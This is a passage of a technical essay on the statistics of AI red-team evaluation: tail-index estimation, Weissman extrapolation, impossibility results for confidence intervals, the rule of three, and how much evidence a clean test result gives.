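Hall and Welsh (1984), in *Best Attainable Rates of Convergence for Estimates of Parameters of Regular Variation*, derived lower bounds on the error of any estimator and gave simple estimators that attain the corresponding rates. Under their theorem for alpha, as restated by Cadena (2015) in *A note on the best attainable rates of convergence*, no estimator converges faster than the rate above over certain neighbourhoods of Pareto distributions.

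Their proof compares an exact Pareto distribution with one that matches it closely up to a severity of about n^(1/(alpha + 2 beta)) and has a slightly different tail index beyond that point. Of n trials, only about n^(2 beta/(alpha + 2 beta)) exceed that severity. That many trials can determine a tail index only to within about one over the square root of their number, which is the Hall–Welsh rate again. If the two indices differ by less than this, no method can reliably tell the distributions apart. With 10,000 trials and the exponents of the running example, the tail index changes at a severity of about 40, and only about 40 trials exceed it.

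Drees (2001), in *Minimax Risk Bounds in Extreme Value Theory*, writes the same rate as n^(-rho/(2 rho + 1)), where rho = beta/alpha is positive. The Hill estimator attains this rate with a suitable k, as do several other estimators. Drees also found that confidence intervals from the Hill estimator are typically only a few percent longer than the shortest possible fixed-length intervals. New estimators could therefore improve little on it under the same assumptions.

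For alpha = 1.5 and beta = 0.5, the error in the estimate of alpha shrinks as n^(-0.2), so halving it takes 2^5 = 32 times as many trials. An evaluator who has 10,000 trials and wants an error one tenth as large would need a billion, as many as the whole deployment in the original example. The distribution of the maximum approaches the Fréchet law faster, at n^(-1/3). Estimating alpha is slower because most trials fall below the threshold and contribute nothing to the estimate. Comparing two models involves two such errors, and Zhou derives a separate minimum sample size for that case.

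The optimal k grows only like n^0.4 here. Increasing the trials from 10,000 to a million should raise k from about 270 to about 1,700, so the share of trials above the threshold should fall from 2.7% to 0.17%. In practice, analysts often fix the share instead. For example, *Conditional Extreme Market Risk Forecasting from Intraday Return Curves* (2026) sets k at 7% of the positive losses and checks how sensitive the results are to that choice.

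Choosing k well requires knowledge that evaluators rarely have. Hall and Welsh, in *Adaptive Estimates of Parameters of Regular Variation*, observe that the best construction depends substantially on unknown features of the distribution, and propose adaptive methods that learn them from the sample. Carpentier and Kim (2013), in *Adaptive confidence intervals for the tail coefficient*, also note that the second-order exponent, beta, is generally unknown, but report that an adaptive estimator can match the optimal rate up to a factor that grows extremely slowly, as a power of log log n. The estimator still cannot beat the optimal rate, and a rate of n^(-0.2) is slow even when beta is known.

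Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri (2025), in *Adaptive tail index estimation*, call the choice of k a major bottleneck in applications. Their own rule searches a short list of candidate values and needs a formula for the sampling error but not for the bias. It has finite-sample guarantees and works for every Pareto-type tail, but its margin of error is wider. With k = 270, their explicit bound on sampling error at 95% confidence is 21% of 1/alpha, compared with a standard error of 6%, and the bound does not account for bias.

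### From the tail index to a forecast of harm

Suppose the evaluator wants the severity that a single use exceeds with probability p, where p is much smaller than 1/n. Ishay Weissman proposed the standard extrapolation in 1978. About k/n of the trials exceed X_(k+1), and a Pareto tail says how far to go from there:

estimated severity = X_(k+1) (k/(np))^H,

where H is the Hill estimator. Taking logarithms turns this into

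log(estimated severity) = log X_(k+1) + H log(k/(np)).

Any error in H is therefore multiplied by log(k/(np)). Charpentier and Flachaire give the resulting standard error of the forecast, as a fraction of the true severity, as roughly

sqrt(1 + [log(k/(np))]^2) / (alpha sqrt(k)).

The 1 under the root comes from the uncertainty about the starting point X_(k+1). In a long extrapolation it hardly matters.

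For the forecast to converge to the true value as trials accumulate, sqrt(k) must grow faster than the logarithm. *The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019) includes a precise version of this condition for tails with a negative second-order parameter rho. If k is small enough for the bias to be negligible, Weissman's estimate is consistent if and only if log(np)/sqrt(k) tends to 0. A more extreme target therefore requires more exceedances.

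Take the running example again, with 10,000 trials, k = 270 and p = 10^(-7), a harm that one use in ten million exceeds. The true severity at this level is about 46,600. The forecast goes as follows:

- The threshold X_(k+1) is about 13.1.
- The Hill estimator has mean 0.631, while the true 1/alpha is 0.667. Its standard deviation is 0.039.
- The extrapolation factor k/(np) is 270,000, and its logarithm is 12.5.
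- The forecast centres on 13.1 × 270,000^0.631, which is about 35,000.
- One standard error in either direction gives a range from about 21,000 to 57,000.

The central forecast is a quarter too low, and if different red teams repeated the exercise, about 73% of them would forecast too little harm. Every 0.01 of error in 1/alpha changes the forecast by 13%. If the evaluator used the bound of Lederer and colleagues instead of the standard error, the margin for sampling error alone would be a factor of about six in either direction.

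For the deployment of a billion queries, p is 10^(-9). The true severity rises to a million, the forecast centres on about 630,000, and the one-standard-error range is 330,000 to 1.2 million. The evaluator is using the same estimate of alpha to extrapolate further.

The next table repeats the forecast for p = 10^(-7) with different choices of k. The right answer is 46,600 in every row.

| k | Threshold | Centre of forecast | One standard error either way |
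|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38 | 40,000 | 15,000 to 108,000 |
| 270 | 13 | 35,000 | 21,000 to 57,000 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 30,000 | 23,000 to 39,000 |
| 3,000 | 3.0 | 25,000 | 21,000 to 30,000 |

The evaluator who keeps 3,000 exceedances gets the narrowest range but the worst forecast. Even a 95% interval around 25,000, from about 18,000 to 35,000, misses the true value.

More trials make this worse if the evaluator keeps a fixed share of them. With a million trials and the conventional 7%, k is 70,000. The forecast centres on about 31,000 with a standard error of only 3%, so the evaluator would be very sure of a number that is a third too low. With k = 1,700, the same trials give a forecast centred on 42,000, with a standard error about five times as large and a range of 36,000 to 49,000, which contains the true value.

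### The direction of the error

These forecasts are too low because D is positive, which makes the Hill estimator overestimate alpha. When D is negative, the forecasts are too high. For example, the upper tail x^(-1.5) - x^(-2) has the same alpha and beta but D = -1. With k = 270, the forecast for p = 10^(-7) centres on about 105,000, while the true severity is about 46,300.

Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation*, stress that overestimating the tail index alpha is worse than underestimating it. An engineer who underestimates alpha builds a dike higher than necessary, but one who overestimates it may understate the probability of a catastrophe by orders of magnitude. If the estimate is (1 + theta) alpha, with theta > 0, the estimated probability of exceeding x is too low by a factor of x^(theta alpha), which grows without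 limit as x grows.

To remedy this, they shrink the estimate of alpha from 1/H to (1 - theta)/H. For a fixed theta, the probability of still overestimating alpha then falls exponentially in k, at the rate -theta - log(1 - theta) per exceedance. They also prove that, among estimators that use the same k observations and do not depend on the unit of measurement, no other achieves this rate with less bias.

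In the running example with k = 270, a theta of 0.1 raises the centre of the forecast from 35,000 to about 84,000, nearly twice the true severity, but reduces the chance of forecasting too little harm from 73% to about 14%. That may well be a good trade for a safety decision, but it does not make the forecast more accurate, and the right theta depends on a bias that the evaluator does not know.

### What an exact Pareto tail would save

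All these difficulties disappear if the tail is exactly Pareto from a known starting point. The evaluator can then use every trial (k = n) without bias. In *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025) quantify this benefit by calculating how many independent samples are needed to estimate the probability p of exceeding a fixed level to within 10%, with 95% confidence.

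The naive method is to count exceedances. Ahn and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly 480/p samples, while the usual normal approximation gives about 384/p. At p = 10^(-7), either figure means billions of trials. If severities follow an exact Pareto distribution, the number of samples needs to grow only like [log(1/p)]^2, because the relative error in the estimated probability is about log(1/p) times the relative error in alpha, which shrinks like 1/sqrt(n). At p = 10^(-7), about 210,000 trials are enough to guarantee the required accuracy under their formula. The order of growth is the same if the evaluator also has to estimate where the distribution starts, because the smallest observation quickly gets close to that point.

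This result assumes that severities follow a Pareto law over their whole range, not just approximately in the tail. Ahn and colleagues obtain much worse results under weaker assumptions. For samples from a generalized Pareto distribution, they find that their estimator needs more data than simple counting when p is about one in a million or larger, and they conclude that counting may be preferable to extreme value theory for such probabilities.

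That conclusion depends partly on their estimator. They combine an adaptive Hill estimator, which is biased for a generalized Pareto distribution, with an estimate of the scale from averages. A maximum likelihood fit doesn't have this bias. At xi = 0.5, the value in their simulations, the standard variance formula for a maximum likelihood fit implies that about 430,000 samples would be enough for p = 10^(-6), compared with 384 million for counting. Extreme value methods can therefore need far fewer samples than counting when the fitted family is right.

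Another of their experiments is harder to explain away. They drew samples from a density proportional to (log(1 + x)/(1 + x))^3, which has a Pareto-type tail with alpha = 2 and a logarithmic factor, so its second-order parameter is zero. They fitted generalized Pareto distributions above a wide range of thresholds. For a probability of about one in a million, the estimate was still more than 10% off after a billion samples. That many samples would contain about a thousand exceedances, so simply counting them would give a standard error of 3%.

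The running example lies between these extremes. Suppose the evaluator wants the forecast of the harm at p = 10^(-7) to have a typical error of 10%. If the tail were exactly Pareto with alpha = 1.5 and a known starting point, about 11,500 trials would be enough. If the evaluator assumed nothing about the tail and read the severity directly from the ranked trials, about 440 million would be needed. With the actual tail, x^(-1.5) + x^(-2), Weissman's method needs between eight and nine million trials. The extra term, x^(-2), contributes less than 0.5% of the probability at the target severity, yet it raises the required number of trials more than 700-fold. Eight or nine million trials are enough only if the evaluator picks the best k, which depends on beta and D.

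## Can the data show that there are enough trials?

The figure of eight or nine million trials came from formulas that contain alpha, beta, C and D, which an evaluator doesn't know. The natural plan is to estimate them from the trials already run, calculate a margin of error for alpha, and keep testing until that margin is small enough.

This plan needs a confidence interval with two properties. It has to contain the true alpha about 95% of the time, for every tail that the evaluator considers possible. It also has to be *adaptive*, which means about as narrow as the beta of the actual tail permits, even though the evaluator doesn't know beta. Carpentier and Kim proved that no interval has both properties over the class of tails satisfying

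|1 - F(x) - C x^(-alpha)| ≤ C' x^(-alpha-beta).

This is Hall's class with an upper limit on the departure from a Pareto tail instead of an equation for it. The departure must shrink at least as fast as x^(-beta), but it need not have any particular shape. A class with a small beta therefore contains every class with a larger beta, and an exact Pareto tail belongs to all of them. To know how narrow the interval may be, the evaluator would have to test whether the tail belongs to a fast-converging class or only to the slower class that contains it. No test can do this reliably for every tail, because some tails in the slower class are extremely close to the faster one.

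### Two tails that 10,000 trials cannot tell apart

Carpentier and Kim prove this with a pair of tails like Hall and Welsh's. For example, one model could have the exact Pareto tail x^(-1.5), and a second could have the same tail up to a severity of 40, above which its index drops to 1.35. The second tail is no more irregular than the running example, since its relative departure from its limiting Pareto tail never exceeds x^(-0.5).

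Only about 40 of 10,000 trials reach the severities where the two models differ. A test that wrongly rejects the exact Pareto tail 5% of the time would detect the second tail only about 17% of the time. Even for the best possible test, the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to about 74%. Yet the return level for a billion uses is a million under the exact Pareto tail and about three million under the second.

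An adaptive interval would have to be narrow for the first tail, where 10,000 trials determine alpha to within about 0.03, and include 1.35 for the second. An evaluator could use such an interval as a test, declaring the tail exactly Pareto whenever the interval was narrow and contained 1.5. If the interval had each property 95% of the time, the test's two error rates would add up to at most 15%. No test can bring that sum below 74%, so no such interval exists.

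More trials would settle this case. A million trials contain nearly 4,000 severities above 40, enough to tell a tail index of 1.5 from one of 1.35. But a million trials are no better at detecting a tail whose index changes from 1.5 to 1.44 at a severity of 250 than the smaller sample is at detecting this one. The guarantee is therefore only *pointwise*, meaning that for each tail some number of trials is enough. An evaluator who has one sample and doesn't know the tail needs a *uniform* guarantee, which would require a single number of trials that is enough for every tail, and no such number exists.

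Two tails can also match over the whole range of the data and differ only beyond it. If the index changed at a severity of 10,000, which an exact Pareto trial exceeds with probability one in a million, 99% of samples of 10,000 trials would contain no trial severe enough to show the change. If the evaluator assumes that the relative departure never exceeds x^(-0.5), the index can fall by only about 0.014 at that point, which raises the return level for a billion uses by about 4%. Without some such limit, the change could be of any size.

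### What an evaluator would have to rule out

Carpentier and Kim also worked out how much an evaluator has to exclude before a valid adaptive interval becomes possible. They measure the distance between two tails as the largest gap between their values of x^alpha (1 - F(x)). Write r for beta/alpha in the slower class. Every tail that belongs only to the slower class must then lie at least a certain distance from the faster class, and this *separation* can shrink no faster than

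n^(-r/(2r + 1)),

which is also the best rate for estimating alpha. Their own interval needs a separation larger by a factor of log n. They do not know whether that factor is necessary, but conjecture that some power of log n is.

With r = 1/3, the rate is n^(-0.2), or about 0.16 for 10,000 trials. Ignoring constants, the factor of log n raises this to about 1.5. On the same scale, the running example departs from its limiting Pareto tail by at most 0.82. So for a red team with 10,000 trials, the theorem may exclude tails as ordinary as that one.

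The method extends to a range of possible values of r. Carpentier and Kim run about log n tests along a grid and estimate r to within an error of order 1/log n. This error shrinks very slowly as n grows, but it is small enough, because an error of c/log n in an exponent of n changes the width of the interval only by a constant factor (n^(c/log n) equals e^c).

For large samples, it is sufficient that the departure shrinks at the same rate as x^(-alpha-beta), and no faster, staying between two fixed multiples of it from some severity onwards. The running example meets this condition, but an evaluator can't confirm it from the trials because it rules out the tails that the trials can't detect. The evaluator also has to choose C', and Carpentier and Kim say there is "no simple answer" to how. A larger C' covers more tails but widens the interval.

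Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile*, reached a similar conclusion for a different family of tails. They showed that any confidence interval valid over the whole family must be at least as long, up to a constant, as the worst bias in that family. To account for this bias, they add a bound on it to the usual margin of error, but the user has to supply the bound.

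They simulated intervals that make no allowance for bias. Nominal 95% intervals for 1/alpha contained the true value in only 51% to 92% of samples, depending on the tail and the sample size. For one tail with alpha = 1, coverage fell from 88% with 250 observations to 73% with 1,000, because the interval shrank faster than the bias. For that tail, the wider intervals that allow for bias contained the true value in 98% to 99% of samples, and with 1,000 observations they were a little over twice as long. The extra length seems reasonable, provided that the bound on the bias is right.

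### Estimating alpha well without knowing how well

The impossibility result concerns the margin of error. The estimate itself can adapt to an unknown beta at the small log log n cost already mentioned. Carpentier and Kim (2013), in *Adaptive and minimax optimal estimation of the tail coefficient*, constructed such an estimator, with an error that shrinks like

(n/log log n)^(-r/(2r + 1)),

and proved that no estimator can avoid the log log n factor over their class. With r = 1/3, this factor increases the error by about 17% for 10,000 trials and 25% for a billion, again ignoring constants.

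To estimate alpha, the method divides the share of trials above e^j by the share above e^(j+1), for a whole number j, and takes the logarithm. Raising j reduces the bias but leaves fewer trials, so the method uses the smallest j whose estimate agrees, within sampling error, with the estimates at all higher thresholds that still have enough data.

An evaluator who doesn't know beta can therefore get nearly as good an estimate as one who does, but can't tell from the data how accurate that estimate is. The safe option is to assume the smallest plausible beta and the largest plausible C', which gives a wide interval even if the tail is exactly Pareto.

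### Why beta is hard to estimate

Suppose an evaluator of the running example already knew that alpha is 1.5 and C is 1. The tail exceeds its Pareto part by 32% at a severity of 10 and by 10% at a severity of 100. The ratio of these two excesses is 10^0.5, so beta is 0.5. But 10,000 trials contain only about 11 severities above 100, so the sampling error there is about 30%, three times the excess the evaluator is trying to measure. In practice, the evaluator wouldn't know alpha or C either.

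Even with unlimited data in this range, the calculation would work only if the departure already behaved like D x^(-beta). Any further terms in the tail bias the estimate of beta, just as D x^(-beta) biases the estimate of alpha. Statisticians therefore often add a *third-order condition*, which limits how large those further terms can be and so gives a rate of convergence for the estimate of beta. To justify a margin of error for alpha in this way, the evaluator has to assume something about an even finer detail of the tail.

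The estimate of beta can converge without a third-order condition. Carpentier and Kim note that Hall and Welsh estimated beta consistently in 1985 assuming only the exact form of Hall's class, although their guarantee for alpha was pointwise. In the wider class, where the departure has only an upper limit, no estimator of beta is consistent for every tail.

Rounding is enough to take a distribution out of Hall's class. Carpentier and Kim simulated Pareto severities with alpha = 2, rounded them up to whole numbers, and applied standard intervals that rely on an estimate of beta. One of these intervals contained the true 1/alpha in 86 of 100 runs with 1,000 observations, 16 with 10,000 and 7 with 100,000. It used too many observations because it overestimated beta. Their adaptive interval contained the true value in all 100 runs at the largest sample size, but it was 27 times as wide. For Cauchy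 data, the adaptive interval contained the true value in 52 runs with 1,000 observations and 94 with 10,000. Counts of deaths or injuries are whole numbers, so this problem could easily arise with real harms.

### A million observations and a wrong answer

Logarithmic factors cause worse trouble, because they put the tail outside all the classes with a positive beta. Mansanarez and colleagues simulated 30 samples of a million observations each from the tail

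1 - F(x) = e^2.5 x^(-2.5)/log x, for x above e.

The true alpha is 2.5, but the Hill estimator gave an average of 2.89, with a standard deviation of 0.02, when it used the 20,000 largest observations. The bias was about 17 times the standard deviation, so an evaluator relying on the usual margin of error would have been almost certain of a wrong value.

On a log-log plot, this tail has a slope of 2.5 + 1/log x, ignoring the sign. At the threshold, a severity of about 9.4, the slope is still 2.95. It comes within 0.1 of its limit of 2.5 only at a severity of about 22,000, which one observation in 59 billion exceeds.

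To correct the estimate, Mansanarez and colleagues estimate the local shape of the tail and search near the Hill estimate for the alpha that fits it best. This lowered the average only from 2.89 to between 2.79 and 2.81, and raised the standard deviation to between 0.11 and 0.13. The root-mean-square error fell from 0.39 to about 0.32. The correction had little chance of doing better because it searched only within 0.3 of the Hill estimate, and a search starting from 2.89 can't reach the true value of 2.5. Mansanarez and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept. A wider search might do better, but would probably also add variance.

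As a rule of thumb, Sasaki and Wang suggest that users who have no bound on the bias allow for a bias of 10% of the estimate. This would be enough for the running example, where the Hill estimator is off by about 5% at k = 270. It fails for the logarithmic tail, where the upper end of the interval for 1/alpha would be about 0.385, below the true value of 0.4.

The evaluator cares about the forecast of harm. Extrapolating from the 20,000 largest observations with alpha = 2.89, Weissman's method gives about 3,100 for the severity that one use in a billion exceeds, with a standard error of 4%. The true severity is about 4,600, far outside the margin of error. Using the limiting alpha of 2.5 from the same threshold would make the forecast worse, at about 7,800. This supports Belzile and Davison's view that a shape fitted to the data can extrapolate better than the limiting one.

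### What the usual diagnostics can reject

Analysts normally check a fit before trusting it, most often with a *Hill plot*, which shows the Hill estimate for each value of k. They look for a range of k where the estimate stays level. The table below gives the average estimates for a million observations from the logarithmic tail. The correct value is 2.5 in every row.

| k | Average estimate of alpha | One standard error |
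|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 3.06 | 0.01 |
| 20,000 | 2.89 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 2.80 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 2.74 | 0.19 |

The plot gives good reason to reject k = 200,000. But as k drops from 20,000 to 200, the estimate falls by only 0.15, less than its standard error at k = 200. An analyst would probably see a level stretch around 2.8 and take it as confirmation.

Threshold scans make this comparison formal. Sasaki and Wang calculate how much wider an interval must be if the analyst tries many values of k. A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. It must extend 2.54 if k varies by a factor of two, and 3.08 if k varies by a factor of a hundred. The extra width accounts for trying many values of k, but bias needs a separate allowance.

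Lederer and colleagues' rule increases k until the estimate differs from one at a smaller k by more than sampling error can explain. With a dozen candidate values, k = 20,000 would pass for a typical sample from the logarithmic tail. The estimates of 1/alpha at 20,000 and 2,000 differ by about 0.012, and the rule allows a difference of about 0.05. Their theorem bounds the error of the final estimate, even for this tail once the sample is large enough. But the bound depends on the largest candidate k at which the bias is smaller than the sampling error, and the evaluator doesn't know that k. Lederer and colleagues conjecture that no universal method can bound this k from below without further assumptions.

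A goodness-of-fit test can reject a tail for reasons unrelated to alpha. Mansanarez and colleagues built a test from their measure of local shape and tried it on samples of 100,000 observations. It rejected an exact Pareto distribution in 5% of runs and the distribution whose probability is rearranged between whole numbers in 95%, although both have alpha = 2.5 and their maxima converge to the same Fréchet law. The researchers interpret a rejection as a sign of an irregular density, and the test is useful for finding those. A pass can be just as uninformative about alpha, as with the tail whose index changes to 1.35 at a severity of 40.

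Bias-corrected estimators estimate the second-order term and subtract its effect. Neves and Xu, for example, derive a reduced-bias version of their block-maxima estimator from a second-order condition. The correction can help a great deal when the assumed form is right, as it would be for the running example. But Carpentier and Kim explain that these methods assume the bias keeps a definite shape along the entire tail, and that in their wider class nobody can infer that shape from a finite sample.

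With each of these methods, the analyst compares some of the observed severities with others, or with a curve fitted to them. Suppose that a model with the exact Pareto tail x^(-1.5) also has a second failure mode, which occurs once in 100,000 trials and produces severities above 1,000 with a tail index of 1. About 90% of red teams running 10,000 trials would not see this second mode, and their plots, scans and tests would come out as if it didn't exist. But the second mode would raise the return level for a billion uses from one million to about ten million.

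## Can a finite sample bound the worst case without assumptions about the tail?

Every forecast so far has relied on a curve to extrapolate from the severities in the test to larger ones. An evaluator who doesn't trust any curve can still prove a few results from i.i.d. trials, because some probabilities are the same for every severity distribution F. These results concern how often severe harms occur, and none of them limits how severe a harm can be.

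### The rule of three

Suppose n trials produced no failures. If the true failure rate were p, a clean result like this would have probability (1 - p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is no higher than this. Statisticians call the approximation the *rule of three*, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand with formalising it in 1983. It is the zero-failure case of the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, an exact confidence interval for a failure rate. Some researchers report the two-sided version, whose upper limit is about 3.7/n.

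After 10,000 trials without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%, whatever the tail looks like. A rate of 0.03% would still mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Showing with the same confidence that the expected number is below one would take three billion trials without a failure.

The rule of three also bounds the probability of exceeding a given severity, if "failure" is defined as any result above a level chosen in advance. The same bound holds when the level is the worst severity seen in the test, even though that level wasn't chosen in advance. If a single use exceeds some level with probability p, all n trials stay below that level with probability (1 - p)^n, which is less than 5% when p = 3/n. So with 95% confidence, a single use exceeds the worst tested severity with probability at most 3/n. The worst of 10,000 results is therefore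 an upper limit, at that confidence, on the return level for about 3,300 uses, which is fewer than the test contained.

### The chance of a new record

The chance that deployment produces something worse than testing did is also the same for every continuous F. Put the n tested severities and the N future ones together. All of them are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest, and the largest is among the future ones with probability

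N/(n + N).

With 10,000 trials and a billion uses, the chance that at least one use is more severe than every trial is 99.999%. Ties in severity can only lower this chance. The evaluator would need 19 billion trials for a 95% chance that the worst tested severity remains the worst after a billion uses.

*The Theory of Exceedances* (Rich, 1968) gives a more general formula, derived for NASA, which had to leave vehicles on a launch pad in the wind. The strongest wind at Cape Kennedy in the 17 years from 1950 to 1966 was 62 knots, and the chance that this record would not be exceeded in the next four years was 17/21, or 81%. NASA had about four years of records for every future year, whereas the evaluator has one trial for every 100,000 uses.

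Rich also gives the expected number of future observations above the old record, N/(n + 1). Here that is about 100,000 uses, with a standard deviation almost as large. These formulas don't estimate how far the new severities exceed the old record. That usually matters for AI harms, whereas Rich remarks that the exact strength of a wind doesn't matter if it is strong enough to blow a vehicle over.

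### Why severity has no such limit

Suppose the evaluator wants an upper limit on severity itself. Take any rule that turns n severities into a finite limit, and any model with severity distribution F. For some large enough H, the rule's limit is below H in 99% of samples from this model. Now suppose a second model behaves like the first, except that each use has a 1/n chance of causing a harm of size H instead.

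All n trials of the second model miss this harm with probability (1 - 1/n)^n, or about 37%. When they miss it, the results have the same distribution as results from the first model, so the rule gives a limit below H 99% of the time. But the second model's return level for any N above n is at least H, because a single use reaches H with probability at least 1/n. The limit is therefore too low for the second model in at least 36% of tests. H can be arbitrarily large, so no rule can guarantee 95% confidence for every F.

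Rarer harms make the problem worse. If the harm occurs once in 100 million uses, 10,000 trials have a 99.99% chance of missing it, while a billion uses have a 99.995% chance of including it. An upper limit on the future maximum would then be too low about 99% of the time.

This argument applies when single uses can cause a harm with probability just above 1/N and n trials would still miss it more than 5% of the time. That is possible whenever N is larger than about n/3, which is where the rule of three stops applying. So the worst tested severity is a valid limit on the return level for up to n/3 uses, and without further assumptions no method gives a valid limit for more uses.

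*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proved that samples also cannot provide a useful confidence interval for the mean. The theorem covers any class of distributions with finite means in which every number is the mean of some member and any mixture of two members is also a member. If a method is certain to produce a bounded interval for even one distribution in the class, its worst-case coverage, meaning the lowest probability of containing the true mean for any member, is zero. The proof again adds a small probability of a very large value. If that probability is 1/(100n), a sample of n misses the value about 99% of the time, but the value can be large enough to move the mean anywhere.

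Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, restates the theorem for samplers who decide after every observation whether to continue. The theorem therefore still applies to an evaluator who keeps testing until the results look convincing. Chen adds that the same reasoning rules out using a sample to set upper limits on the variance or on the largest value a distribution can produce, which here is the worst possible harm.

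Standard methods do not reveal this problem. The *bootstrap*, for example, measures uncertainty by resampling the observed data. If a model does no harm except for a disaster too rare to appear in the test, every trial scores zero, so every bootstrap sample contains only zeros and the confidence interval for the average harm runs from zero to zero. *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) uses a similar example to explain why bootstrap intervals have zero worst-case coverage despite their pointwise guarantee.

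### Lower limits are still possible

The worst possible harm is at least as large as any harm the red team has observed, so a finite sample can set a lower limit on it. But adding a rare disaster to the distribution can raise the worst case without limit. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, studied properties with a similar asymmetry, such as the number of peaks in a distribution's density. A statistician can say with 95% confidence that a density has at least three peaks, but not that it has at most three, since extra peaks may be too small to detect.

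Donoho's procedure forms a 95% confidence region of distributions close to the data and reports the smallest value of the property among them. The largest value would be useless for severities. With 10,000 trials, a standard 95% band around the observed distribution function extends 1.36 percentage points in each direction, so it includes distributions that put about 1% of their probability on arbitrarily large harms.

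Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply one-sided reasoning to a model's answers to a single prompt. A language model builds an answer from *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The possible answers form a tree, and the probability of any branch is the product of the probabilities along it. The researchers steer their search towards branches likely to be harmful, check them with a classifier, and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. If the classifier's labels define what counts as harmful, this total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, however badly the search went. That guarantee is stronger than 95% confidence because it involves no sampling error.

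The researchers could also get an upper limit from the tree by adding up the probabilities of the harmless branches and subtracting the total from 1. But to prove that harmful answers are less likely than one in a million, they would need to find harmless branches containing more than 99.9999% of the probability. This is rarely practical, because the number of branches grows exponentially with the length of the answer. Nazeri and colleagues propose only lower limits from the tree and use Clopper–Pearson sampling for upper limits.

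### Assumptions that restore an upper limit

To set a finite upper limit on severity, an evaluator has to make an assumption that rules out the added disaster. The table gives the resulting limits on the return level for a billion uses, after 10,000 trials.

| Assumption | Upper limit on the return level |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| No harm can exceed B | B |
| The mean is at most m | 1 billion × m |
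| The mean is at most m and the standard deviation at most s | m + 32,000 × s |
| The tail is exactly Pareto from a known starting point | About 1.25 times the estimate |

If the harm has a known cap B, the worst case is bounded by B, and the 10,000 trials do not lower that bound. They do help to bound the average. If all n trials scored zero, the rule of three limits the mean to 3B/n with 95% confidence. For an AI agent whose payment system blocks spending above $10,000 per task, the formula limits the average loss to $3 per task. For deaths, the only cap that nobody would dispute is the world's population of about 8 billion, which limits the average to 2.4 million deaths per use, a valid bound but too loose to be useful. A tail can also be heavy over the whole range that matters and still end at some distant cap.

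Assuming only a cap on severity loses little statistical precision. Romano and Wolf constructed an interval for mean severity that is valid for every distribution between 0 and 1. In large samples, it is as short as the usual interval based on the normal distribution. An older method, which T. W. Anderson published in 1967, needs nearly six times as many observations for the same precision when the data are uniform. The main difficulty is justifying the cap, which is easier when a payment limit bounds the loss than when the harm comes from a leaked weapon design.

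The two moment limits come from standard inequalities. By *Markov's inequality*, a non-negative severity with mean m reaches a with probability at most m/a. Setting m/a to 1/N gives a return level of at most mN. *Chebyshev's inequality* also uses the standard deviation, and its limit grows with the square root of N instead of N. Both limits are safe but often very loose. In the running example, the mean is about 3.8, so Markov's limit is 3.8 billion, while the true return level is about one million. Chebyshev's limit does not apply there because the variance is infinite.

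Moment assumptions also have to come from outside the trials. By Bahadur and Savage's theorem, no sample can provide an upper limit on an unknown mean, so replacing m with the sample average would bring back the original problem. Insurers may have both decades of claims data and policy limits that cap each claim, but developers of a new model have neither.

Assuming an exact Pareto tail gives by far the tightest limit but rules out the most possibilities. For the tail whose index drops from 1.5 to 1.35 at a severity of 40, 10,000 trials will usually give an upper limit of about 1.25 million under this assumption, less than half the true return level. Assuming only a Pareto-type tail would rule out far less, but the power law could then begin at any severity, so the added disaster would be possible again.

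### How much evidence is a clean result?

Many safety evaluations avoid severity altogether and only record passes and failures. Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift an evaluator's belief that such a model is safe. The argument compares two hypotheses: that the harm rate is p, which would be too high, or that it is r times p, which would be acceptable. By Bayes' rule, the evaluator multiplies the odds in favour of the high rate by the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result under the high rate divided by its probability under the low one. For n clean trials this is

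[(1 - p)/(1 - rp)]^n ≈ exp(-np(1 - r)).

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If a model's rate of harmful responses is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower, given no harmful responses to the 520 prompts, is 0.77. An evaluator who had thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 43%.

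To divide the odds by a chosen factor, the evaluator needs about

n = log(factor)/(p(1 - r))

trials. Kaur mostly sets r to one half. If 100,000 trials are the most an evaluator can afford, a clean result can halve the odds only when p is above about 1.4 × 10^(-5), or one in 72,000. Below that rate, even a perfect score is weak evidence. Kaur concludes that evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks there and rely on other kinds of evidence.

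Kaur's table of required sample sizes includes the following:

| Aim of a clean result | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the odds by 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Be less than 5% likely if the rate is p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

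The second row is the rule of three. The factor needed depends on the stakes. If deploying an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the evaluator should require the odds that the model is unsafe to fall by a factor of 100.

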